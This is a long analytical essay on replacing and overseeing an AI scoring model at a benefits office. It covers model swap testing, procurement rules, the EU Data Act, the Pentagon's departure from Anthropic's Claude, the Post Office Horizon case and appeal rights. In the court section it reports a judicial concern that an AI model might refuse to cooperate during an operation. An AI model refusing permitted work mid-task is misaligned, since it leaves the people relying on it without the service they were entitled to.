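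Some of the developers already used an abstraction layer, software that sends requests to different models through a common interface. They still made 70% of their changes late, compared with 72% for developers without a layer. Kim concludes that a layer makes the change smaller, but the data don't clearly support this. Developers with a layer added a median of 20 lines of code and those without added eight, perhaps because projects with a layer are larger. Longer notice seems to matter more. When OpenAI gave a year's warning that it would close one service, only about 13% of changes were late, though that change required rewriting code, which may also have encouraged developers to plan.

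Applications that relied only on prompts needed a median of six new lines, while the 62 fine-tuned ones needed 693, because developers cannot carry the extra training over to a new model. The benefits office's system would be in the fine-tuned group. Few developers checked whether the new model behaved like the old one, and only 4.5% of the changes mentioned any evaluation. Some failures went unnoticed, including one in an application that identified dog breeds, which answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared. A scoring system that failed in the same way would give every claimant the same score.

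Average test results can hide many changes in individual cases. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably better or worse on a question if the chance of a correct answer changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. On a test of following instructions, upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 1.9 points, but the newer model was reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%.

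The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the strict score on the same test by 3.9 points. Under looser scoring that allowed small differences in format, the score fell by only 0.04 points. A caseworker reading the answers might not notice the change, but a program built for the old format could stop working. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes fail, so routine office work would probably show less change. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found similar turnover in small open models, where updates reliably changed 21% of answers in one case and 28% in another. Asking each question only once missed 42% of those changes.

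The evidence on prompts is more reassuring, because the average loss from moving them to another model can be small. When *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved model-specific prompts among eleven models, accuracy on a reasoning test fell by an average of 1.4%. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search company Tursio's old prompts passed all its tests on the original model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5. Rewriting the prompts raised the pass rate on GPT-4.1 to 100%. However, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier research in which the best prompt templates did not transfer even between models of the same family.

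At Verint, the old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on new models, except that two candidate models could not keep to the required output format. Casey and colleagues tried to tailor the prompt to one of the new models and found no clear improvement. Both companies were describing their own products, and both had good tests to guide them. With similar tests, the benefits office could probably repair its prompts fairly cheaply.

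Differences in judgement between models could be more expensive. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gave three models identical instructions for analysing research studies. When the choice of analysis decided the result, the smallest model referred 35 of 200 cases to a human, the middle one 241 of 300 and the largest 198 of 200. If the office received 1,000 difficult claims a week and relied on its model to refer them to caseworkers, the smallest model's referral rate would create work for about four caseworkers and the middle one's for about twenty.

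Models can also make different kinds of mistakes. Two models in *DecisionPivot* detected almost the same share of planted problems, 77.5% and 76.7%, but correctly cleared only 56.5% and 32.7% of the cases without one. An office that measured only how many bad claims each model caught would think the two were interchangeable, and might hold up far more honest claimants after switching from the first to the second.

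*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) found a related weakness in models built to choose from a set of options. If a suitable help article existed, three of these models picked one at least as often as two ordinary language models did. But they correctly answered "none" in only 26–49% of the cases where no article was suitable, compared with 74% and 77% for the language models.

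### A swap test

Before committing, the office can look for such differences by running a second model on past claims. It might draw 2,000 at random and run both models on each claim several times, because the same model can give different answers for the same file. It would then count the claims on which the decision changes between models.

Suppose the models disagree on 120 claims. Caseworkers who can't see either score decide those claims afresh, which is three weeks' work for one person. Their decisions match the new model's on 80 claims and the old one's on 40. The new model is therefore two percentage points more accurate overall, but it gets 40 claims wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these "negative flips". At 10,000 claims a week, switching models would correct 400 mistakes and introduce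 200 new ones each week.

The office should investigate if a large number of decisions change, but the tolerance should apply to new mistakes. A replacement that copied every decision of a flawed model would be useless. The office might require that the new model wrongly hold up no more than 1% of claims that the old one would have paid, with a stricter limit for people who can't afford food. If 30 of the 40 new mistakes in a sample of 2,000 were claims wrongly held up, the rate would be 1.5% and the model would fail. That sample is only just large enough, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 2%.

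Caseworkers also need to check some claims on which the models agree, since comparing two models would never reveal a flaw they share. The claims that staff decide on their weekly practice days, without a score, would be ideal for this.

Past claims can't show how staff and claimants will react to a new model, so the office should also run it alongside the old one for a few weeks before relying on it. It would be sensible to repeat the test every year, even if nobody plans a change, to check whether the office still has a workable alternative and estimate what switching would cost. The test results are stronger evidence that the office can switch than the list of other vendors that Tran warns about.

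Enforcing firm limits outside the model reduces how much the office has to test when it changes models. If the software prevents any claim from being refused without a caseworker's decision, that limit holds whichever model is used, whereas a new model may not follow a prompt instruction to refer doubtful claims as the old one did.

### Whether buyers follow modular rules

American law already encourages federal agencies to buy large computer systems in pieces. PocketLaw's *Section 2308 modular contracting for information technology* reprints the statute, under which each increment must be able to do its main job without the later ones. FindLaw's *Modular contracting* gives the purchasing rules as of January 2025, which added that a contract must not oblige the government to buy further increments. These rules let an agency stop partway, but they don't guarantee replaceable components, because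 a system built in stages can still be impossible to take apart.

According to GAO's *Information Technology Reform* (2017), agencies reported that their chief information officers had certified 62% of major software investments as adequately incremental for the 2017 financial year. Only four of the 24 agencies had a clear policy on what certification required. Many of the others wrote one after the audit, but the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs took until 2022.

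The Defense Department has encouraged open systems for about 30 years, and Congress has since required major weapon programmes to use modular designs with standard interfaces "to the maximum extent practicable". GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) reports that 14 of 20 recent programmes said they were using modular designs to at least some extent, but none of the 20 had formally compared the costs with the benefits. The word "practicable" largely lets the people who would have to do the extra work decide whether it is required, as "significant" does in the American law on reviewing rules.

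Their reasons were mostly short-term. Officials replacing the radar on the B-52 bomber dropped a modular design that they expected to cost $40 million to $60 million, partly because they feared it would delay the project. The project still fell ten months behind schedule because of test failures and other problems. Two programmes based on the same Navy missile took opposite approaches. Navy programme officials decided that a modular design was impracticable, while Air Force leaders rejected a plan to repackage the existing missile and insisted on a modular design, with funding for it.

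A programme that reports a modular design has reached only the first level of use. The auditors did not count how many components buyers later replaced, and GAO found in 2023 that programmes did not consistently plan to verify that their designs were modular. Weapons also differ from office software, since rebuilding a radar costs more than rewriting a prompt. But a benefits office would face the same temptation to save money this year, even if that meant higher costs over the next decade.

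### Approving changes in advance

If every change of model needs new approval, an office may keep a bad model to avoid the paperwork. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in December 2022.

When a manufacturer applies to the FDA to sell a medical device, it can include a plan describing the changes it expects to make later. For an AI device, the plan also assesses the risks and explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a company with software that reads X-rays might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners if accuracy stays above a set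 level. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

A ministry could do the same for the benefits office. The plan might allow new versions of the model and changes to the prompt's wording, as long as each passed the swap test and staff could restore the previous version within a day. A new use for the score would need separate approval. The plan should require staff to compare every new version with the original as well as with the previous one. Otherwise ten updates that each changed 1% of decisions could together change up to 10% without any single update exceeding its limit.

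These plans offer limited protection against lock-in because they make it easier for a manufacturer to improve its own device but don't help a hospital replace that device with a competitor's. It may also be harder to specify in advance which changes to a general-purpose language model are safe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 1,250 AI devices authorised by the FDA as of early 2025, most of them narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess.

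### What modularity costs in performance

Engineers can often make a system work better by fitting its parts closely together. Parnas warned that his preferred design could run much less efficiently if programmers built it carelessly. In the benefits office, a model tuned to the office's own forms and records might make fewer mistakes than one the office could easily replace.

Suppose the closely tuned system would save an extra 500,000 a year, or 2 million over a four-year contract, while the replaceable one would cut the cost of reversal by 3 million. If there is a 30% chance of a flaw and the office is certain to act on it, the replaceable system's expected saving is 0.9 million. On these figures, the office should choose the closely tuned system.

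The comparison changes if the supplier is likely to retire the model during the contract, because the office would then have to replace it whether or not it was flawed. If the replaceable design saved 3 million on that change too, it would be the better choice. As a compromise, the office could fine-tune the model but keep control of the training cases, tests and thresholds, so that it can tune another model later.

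### Flaws in the interface

A clean interface can also preserve the flaw it was meant to make easier to remove. In the benefits office, every model has to produce one number, the risk of an overpayment. Even if the office held a competition every year and installed the most accurate model, its embedded objective would still be to keep overpayments low. The number doesn't account for the harm to people whom the office wrongly turns away. Baldwin and Clark's modules are easy to change because they rely on fixed rules to connect them, and this reliance makes the rules hard to change.

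In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) describe how Google redesigned the interface for extensions to its Chrome browser. The old interface let an ad blocker inspect each request for content and decide whether to stop it. The new one makes extensions declare their rules in advance and limits how many they can use. Google didn't ban any ad blocker, and it defended the change as a way to improve security and speed. Developers disagree about how much the blockers lost in practice. Still, Google's change to a technical specification settled a dispute about what users may block. Firefox kept the old interface, so users who objected could switch browsers.

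Gamba and colleagues see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. The protocol should make agents easier to replace, but its governing board consists of companies that provide the platforms, and organisations representing users have no formal standing. They base their argument on four earlier technologies, including spam filters and automated financial advisers, but some of what happened in each case has other possible explanations. The standard is also new enough that it could still change.

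The benefits office could require every model to return a second number, the chance that the claimant is entitled to the money, along with the main facts behind both estimates. It could score competing models on the valid claims they would delay as well as the overpayments they would prevent. The office's review clause should also cover the interface, and people who help claimants should have a say in what it measures. These changes are easiest to make before the office buys its second model, while less depends on the single score.

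## Leaving a supplier

The benefits office may have to leave its current supplier before it can install a better model. To do so, it needs an exit option, which has legal, contractual and practical parts. Legally, the office needs the right to switch suppliers. The contract sets the terms of departure, such as how much notice the office must give, what help the supplier owes it and who owns the claims history. In practice, the records have to open in another firm's software, and someone needs the authority, staff and budget to manage the move.

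The office has the legal right not to renew its contract any January, but it has little else it would need to change suppliers. The contract doesn't oblige the supplier to hand over the records in a form that others can read, and nobody on the staff has ever moved a service from one supplier to another.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied what people do when a firm or organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the firm believes the people complaining might leave.

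Suppose fixing the scoring model would cost the supplier 2 million, and the rest of the contract would earn it 6 million in profit. A supplier that cares only about money will fix the model if refusing would add more than a one-in-three chance of losing the contract. In the third year, when leaving would cost the office 5 million and save it 20 million, the supplier has good reason to worry that the office will leave. By the ninth year, leaving would cost 23 million, and the supplier can safely ignore the complaint. An exit option can therefore be worth its cost even if the office never leaves.

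Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken complaint. His example was Nigeria's railway, which performed badly even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to road, so the railway lost its most demanding critics, and public money replaced the lost revenue. The same could happen with a scoring model. Suppose ten offices rent the model and only two check for valid claims it has held up. If leaving is easy, those two will go, and the supplier will keep 80% of its income and hear no more about the problem. Claimants at the other eight offices might have done better if the two had stayed and argued. An office that leaves can reduce this harm by publishing its reasons, so that the remaining customers can make the same complaint.

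A threat to leave also does little if the customer is a small part of the supplier's business. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department tried to get the AI developer Anthropic to drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models. An official said that the department might end the relationship, but conceded that it would need "an orderly replacement". Anthropic kept the limits. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, the department had paid the company only $2 million in 2025. By the time of the dispute, Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, about 7,000 times as much. Anthropic also presented the limits as a matter of principle, so a bigger customer might have failed too. A regional benefits office would have no more influence over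 a supplier of that size, though it could matter a lot to a small firm.

### What leaving costs

Switching costs determine whether a threat to leave is credible. According to Tran, an essential service leaving a cloud provider may have to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace the software that handles logins and monitoring, rebuild fine-tuned models and train staff. With an AI service, the office also has to get the new model approved and run the two systems side by side for a while. In the benefits office's third year with its model, the cost of 5 million might break down like this.

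| Item | What the office has to do | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Convert the claims history from the supplier's format | 0.6 |
| Connections | Rewrite the software that sends claims and receives scores | 0.5 |
| Model | Decide past claims by hand, then fine-tune a new model on them | 0.8 |
| Approval | Carry out the swap test, security checks and legal review | 0.5 |
| Overlap | Pay both suppliers for six months | 0.9 |
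| Procedures | Rewrite the manual, letters and targets, and retrain staff | 0.5 |
| Slower work | Employ the equivalent of 40 extra caseworkers for six months | 1.0 |
| Early termination | Pay the old supplier a fee for leaving mid-contract | 0.2 |

The fee is the smallest cost here, although a negotiator would notice it first. The fee and the records together come to 0.8 million, or 16% of the total. Most of the other costs come from work inside the office, so they would remain even if the supplier were as helpful as possible. They are also the most likely to grow as caseworkers leave and more procedures refer to the score.

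### The EU's Data Act

The EU's Data Act deals mainly with records and fees. Its rules on switching suppliers have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover "data processing services", which include cloud computing and most software that customers rent over the internet. The Act doesn't name AI models, but a model that a supplier hosts and rents out probably counts.

The contract can't require a customer to give more than two months' notice before leaving. After the notice period, the provider normally has 30 days to help move the customer's data and other digital assets, and must keep the service running in the meantime. If 30 days isn't technically feasible, the provider has to explain why and can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the move once. After the move, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data before the provider erases it. Until 12 January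 2027 the provider can charge what the switch costs it, but from that date it can't charge for the switch at all. The ban doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

If the benefits office were in the EU, these rights would help it less than they seem to. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have to help a customer get equivalent results from the new service. Other providers have to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data, but they can withhold trade secrets, and a supplier could argue that a fine-tuned model contains some. The Act also exempts services built mainly for one customer from several duties, including the ban on charges. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for a wider range of custom-made services under older contracts. The office's scoring model might well qualify as custom-made.

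There seems to be no published count of customers who have switched under the Act. The nearest evidence is from the UK, where the Competition and Markets Authority's cloud market investigation found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. That figure describes a market outside the EU before the Act applied, so it can't show whether the Act works. A low rate could also mean that most customers are satisfied, although the authority found technical and commercial barriers to switching.

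### Exit plans in finance and in American agencies

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have a stricter duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy in case the provider fails or its service gets worse. The firm must identify alternatives and write a plan for moving the service and its data to another provider or in-house. Its contract must include a transition period during which the old provider keeps providing the service. In November 2025, European supervisors designated 19 technology providers as critical to the financial sector, which placed them under direct oversight.

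DORA requires firms to test their exit plans "sufficiently". A firm could take this to mean moving a real service for a weekend, or talking through the plan in a meeting. Firms also report their technology contracts to supervisors in a standard register. The register records whether an exit plan exists and how easily the firm could replace the provider, but not when anyone last tested the plan. No published figures seem to show how many firms have carried out a full test or how many have used their plans to leave.

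The benefits office could run a small test by asking the supplier for the complete records of 200 claims, loading them into another firm's software and having caseworkers decide the claims. This would take one caseworker about five weeks. If staff couldn't open 30 of the files, the office would learn, while the supplier still wanted its business, that a real move would leave perhaps 15% of its claimants without usable records.

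The White House's budget office issued its current memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, in April 2025, and it applies to contracts from tenders issued at least 180 days later. Agencies are supposed to guard against lock-in from the start by encouraging competition. Their contracts should cover the portability of data and models, the transfer of knowledge and clear pricing, and should let the agency keep using its data and the products made from it after the contract ends. But the memorandum doesn't require agencies to practise leaving a supplier, and it excludes national security systems, where the best-documented American departure from an AI supplier took place. There seem to be no published figures on how often agencies change AI suppliers.

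### The Pentagon's departure from Claude

Claude was the first AI model approved for classified American military networks. The Defense Department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day and allowed six months to replace its services with another provider's.

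A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" in Maven, the Palantir software the military uses for intelligence and targeting. But Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had created to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to doing such searches by hand in Excel.

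Some people also delayed on purpose. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to a new supplier or leave Anthropic in a way that let them return quickly. Making it easy to return is sensible when the decision to leave may be reversed, but it gives people a reason not to finish the move.

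The department missed its end-of-August deadline. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. In October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, which MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* counts as eight months after the designation. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report based on the BBC's, says the department was reportedly still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence the week before the announcement.

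Eight months is far less than Michigan's seven years and well under the contractor's estimate. The department had an order from the top and a great deal of money, and it was replacing a model inside existing software rather than an entire benefits system. It also had other suppliers, and by 1 May it had agreed to use services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

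The move's effect on the quality of the work is harder to judge, because nobody has published a measurement of it. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, but he was defending his department's decision. An anonymous contractor had told Military Times in March that Claude was the best model available. Even less is known about the civilian agencies, some of which had little to replace. The State Department's first contract for Claude, for example, was worth $19,000.

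### Leaving in court

Courts reached different conclusions about the two legal designations of Anthropic. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one was unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. She blocked measures that went further, such as telling military contractors to end unrelated business with the company.

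On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this designation rested on a different statute, which the majority read as not requiring a hostile motive. The majority thought it reasonable for the department to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse.

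*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that contractors using Anthropic's models in federal work face legal risk and disruption until Anthropic wins its case. A business can therefore have to abandon a model it is happy with because one of its customers is in a dispute with the supplier. An exit plan that covers only poor performance or bankruptcy will leave it unprepared for this.

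### Nineteen days without two models

The Pentagon had given itself six months, but Anthropic's customers had almost no warning. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the company received a government order suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order meant it had to disable both models for all its customers, although its other models stayed available. Perez explains that the company could not sort its users by nationality, and cites an Axios report that it had 90 minutes to act.

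Mythos 5 returned first, for a group of American organisations that the government approved on 26 June. Fable 5 followed on 1 July, when it became available worldwide through Anthropic's own services. The Free Press Journal reported that customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms would have to wait longer.

No public account seems to exist of what dependent organisations did in those 19 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need ways to check the nationality of their AI users, but this shows only what lawyers were worried about. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have built much around it, and the easiest response was to go back to an older Claude model. Mythos 5 had gone to a small group of cyber-defenders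 and infrastructure providers, for whom a sudden loss could have been more serious.

The outcome could have been much worse if the order had come a year later, after offices had tuned their prompts and procedures to the model. The Data Act would not have helped, because its timetable begins when a customer decides to leave. A second supplier might not have helped either if the same government could give it the same order. In June OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Perez. The delay affected a new release rather than a model already in use, but it suggests that two American suppliers offer an office outside the United States less protection than they appear to. To guard against this risk, the office would need a model it can run on its own computers, or the manual fallback.

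### Twenty-seven years of Horizon

The UK's Post Office has had far longer to leave its supplier, Fujitsu, and has not yet managed it. Fujitsu provides its accounting system, Horizon, which is not an AI system. According to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*, faulty Horizon software made it look as though money was missing from branch accounts, and more than 900 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted. A High Court judge ruled in December 2019 that early versions of Horizon had been unreliable, though he thought the version then in use was much better.

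The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu dates from 28 July 1999. A 2021 notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, extended it to 31 March 2024, with an option for another year. Later notices moved the end to March 2026 and then to March 2027, and the Post Office is paying another £41 million for the last extension. According to the notice for that extension, a further 6 to 12 months may be necessary, depending on the new supplier's plans, which would bring the contract's total length to more than 28 years.

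The notices also show that the Post Office went 22 years, until 2021, without a process for getting access to the Fujitsu intellectual property it would need in order to leave. It then added one and asked Fujitsu to help with an orderly transfer to a new supplier. A buyer can get such terms most cheaply before it signs, when several firms are still competing for the contract.

British procurement law made it easier to stay with the same supplier. The later notices rely on a regulation that lets a public body extend a contract without a new competition when changing contractor is impracticable for economic or technical reasons and would cause significant inconvenience or duplicate costs. This is reasonable for a system that branches need every working day. But it means a high switching cost, which should worry the buyer, is also the legal justification for another extension.

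The Post Office has tried to replace Horizon more than once. The Stack mentions a failed migration involving the consultancy Accenture. The Post Office later began building its own replacement, New Branch IT, but abandoned the plan after the estimated cost passed £1 billion. PublicTechnology (2024) reported that by October 2024 the Post Office was preparing to spend a further £120 million on Horizon support through contracts it would put out to tender in 2026.

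The Post Office has since chosen two new suppliers. According to its *Horizon Replacement Programme* announcement, Accenture will take over running Horizon from Fujitsu, while Accenture and OneView Commerce build its replacement systems. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) described the delays over the contract for the new till system. OneView Commerce (2026) announced in August that it had signed the contract, worth £141 million before tax, and that branches would get the new system in phases. It gave no completion date.

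If Fujitsu's contract ends in March 2027, more than seven years will have passed since the High Court judgment. Switching costs explain much of the delay, but the Post Office also prolonged it by choosing a replacement it couldn't finish. The new arrangement creates its own dependence. The Post Office awarded Accenture a separate £54 million contract without a tender and did not answer The Stack's question about lock-in.

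### Moving to a supplier with the same flaw

When Accenture takes over from Fujitsu, Post Office branches will still be using Horizon. Changing supplier can also leave an AI system's flaw in place, even if the new supplier brings its own model. If the benefits office gave a new firm the same past cases and the same task of predicting overpayments, the new model would probably turn away the same people.

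Hirschman described a market in which competing firms all sell products with the same defect. Unhappy customers move from one firm to another, and each firm gains about as many as it loses. Because the customers keep looking for something better, they don't join together to demand it.

There is some evidence that AI models share defects. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Test questions are very different from benefit claims, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a rival's model will make different mistakes.

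The effect on the decision to leave can be large. Let s be the chance that the new system has the same flaw. With an avoidable loss L and a cost of reversal k, the expected gain from leaving a flawed system is

(1 − s) × L − k.

With L at 20 million and k at 5 million, the office gains 15 million by switching if the new model is certain to be free of the flaw, and 5 million if there is a 50% chance that the new model has it too. If that chance is above 75%, staying is better. A year later, when k has risen to 8 million, staying is better if the chance is above 60%.

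The office can reduce s before it spends anything on moving. It could correct the training cases, ask bidders to predict which claims are valid as well as which will lead to overpayments, and test each candidate on claims that caseworkers have decided by hand. Suppose this costs 0.5 million and lowers s from 80% to 30%. The expected result of leaving would then change from a loss of 1 million to a gain of 8.5 million.

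The current supplier could also retrain its model on the corrected cases. If it offers to do this for 1 million, and the retrained model passes the same tests, the office has no reason to spend 5 million on leaving. The supplier is much more likely to make that offer if it knows that a competitor's model has already passed.

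## The right to contest a decision

A supplier has little reason to retrain its model until somebody shows that it makes mistakes, and the people the model wrongly turns away are often the first to know. The right to contest a decision lets them make someone with authority review it. A challenge could get a claimant at the benefits office her money. If someone at the office looks at the challenges together, they could also be the earliest warning of a flaw in the objective built into the model.

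### From refusal to remedy

To get a wrong decision changed, a person has to learn that an automated system was involved and understand the decision well enough to dispute it. She then has to file a challenge in time, reach a reviewer with the authority to change the outcome, and receive the remedy. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 10,000 claims over several years, and people drop out along the way as follows.

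| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 10,000 |
| Learn that a score played a part | 6,000 |
| Understand the refusal well enough to dispute it | 2,000 |
| Appeal before the deadline | 500 |
| Reach a reviewer with authority | 450 |
| Get their money | 400 |

Only 5% of the 10,000 people who were refused appeal. The office overturns 80% of the refusals they challenge, which corrects 400 refusals, or 4% of the total. If each refusal costs the claimant 2,000, appeals recover 0.8 million of the 20 million lost. Making every appeal succeed would help another 100 people, while doubling the number of appeals at the same success rate would help another 400.

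The office's records would not reveal the problem. Suppose it also correctly refuses 40,000 claims, and 2% of those claimants appeal and lose. The records would show 1,300 appeals, 31% of them successful, but not the 9,500 people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

The last step can fail too. Michigan cut Felicia Christian's benefits after she had won her appeals.

### Explanation, review and appeal

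An explanation describes how the office reached its decision. In a human review, a staff member looks at the decision again, sometimes without hearing from the person affected. In an appeal, someone must rule on the person's objection and change the outcome if the objection is right. An office can provide an explanation or a review without providing an appeal.

Suppose the model gives a seasonal hotel worker a score of 82, mainly because she had four employers in a year, and an investigator refuses her claim. The office could tell her that she would have scored 60 with a single employer. This counterfactual explanation would be useful if she accepted the decision and wanted a different result next time. Researchers call that recourse, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes it from contestation, in which the person believes the decision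 was wrong.

The hotel worker thinks the decision was wrong because no benefit rule penalises people for having several employers. She needs a justification, which *Record Sufficiency* (2026), drawing on earlier research, defines as reasons that make a decision acceptable. An explanation of how the model arrived at 82 doesn't address her objection. If the office can't justify the decision, her challenge should succeed.

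*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability more narrowly, as giving people information they can use to demand that someone revoke a decision. An office could meet that definition by writing better letters. But the paper also notes that an error may originate outside the model. If an employer had reported someone else's wages under the hotel worker's name, even an accurate account of the model's reasoning might not reveal the mistake.

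She may not need to understand the model. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) points out that people can contest decisions without fully understanding how an organisation made them. If her payslips prove that she qualifies, the reviewer can pay her without working out where the 82 came from. An office with a limited budget might therefore do better to make appeals easier than to make its explanations more sophisticated.

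The reviewer still needs a record. As *Record Sufficiency* argues, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the organisation never recorded. For each refusal, the benefits office should keep the data the model used, the model's version, the threshold in force that day and the name of the person who decided. Otherwise the reviewer may be unable to reproduce the score once the supplier has updated the model.

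### European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

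An office could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the benefits office's score might count as an automated decision if investigators nearly always follow it, even though a person signs the refusal.

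A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

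Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on most kinds of high-risk AI system, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. It applies even if a person made the final decision. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not include a right to a new decision, so that right would have to come from another law.

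It is unclear when people will be able to rely on Article 86. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that, after the 2026 amendments, the main duties for these high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, whose original start date was 2 August 2026. But the right depends on whether the Act classifies a system as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A claimant would be unwise to count on the right before December 2027.

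### California and Colorado

Businesses must bring systems already in use into line with California's rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services and health care when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. According to Legal 500, a person's involvement counts only if she understands and evaluates the system's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Consumers can opt out of some automated decisions, but a business may not have to offer this if it provides a qualifying human appeal. The rules come from a consumer privacy law that applies to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

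Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI law, takes effect on the same day. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, an organisation must describe the automated system's role in plain language. The person can then ask for human review and reconsideration. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* lists the requirements for a "meaningful" review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence without defaulting to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations and the main factors behind it. These requirements are much more specific than Article 22's "human intervention".

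The right has weak points, however. Organisations have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the organisation that would pay for the review is the first to judge what is reasonable. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that the right to correct personal data does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores, so the hotel worker could correct the number of her employers but not the 82. The law also excludes fraud prevention, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). A supplier could argue that this excludes a model built to predict overpayments, and the argument would be even stronger for a system like MiDAS.

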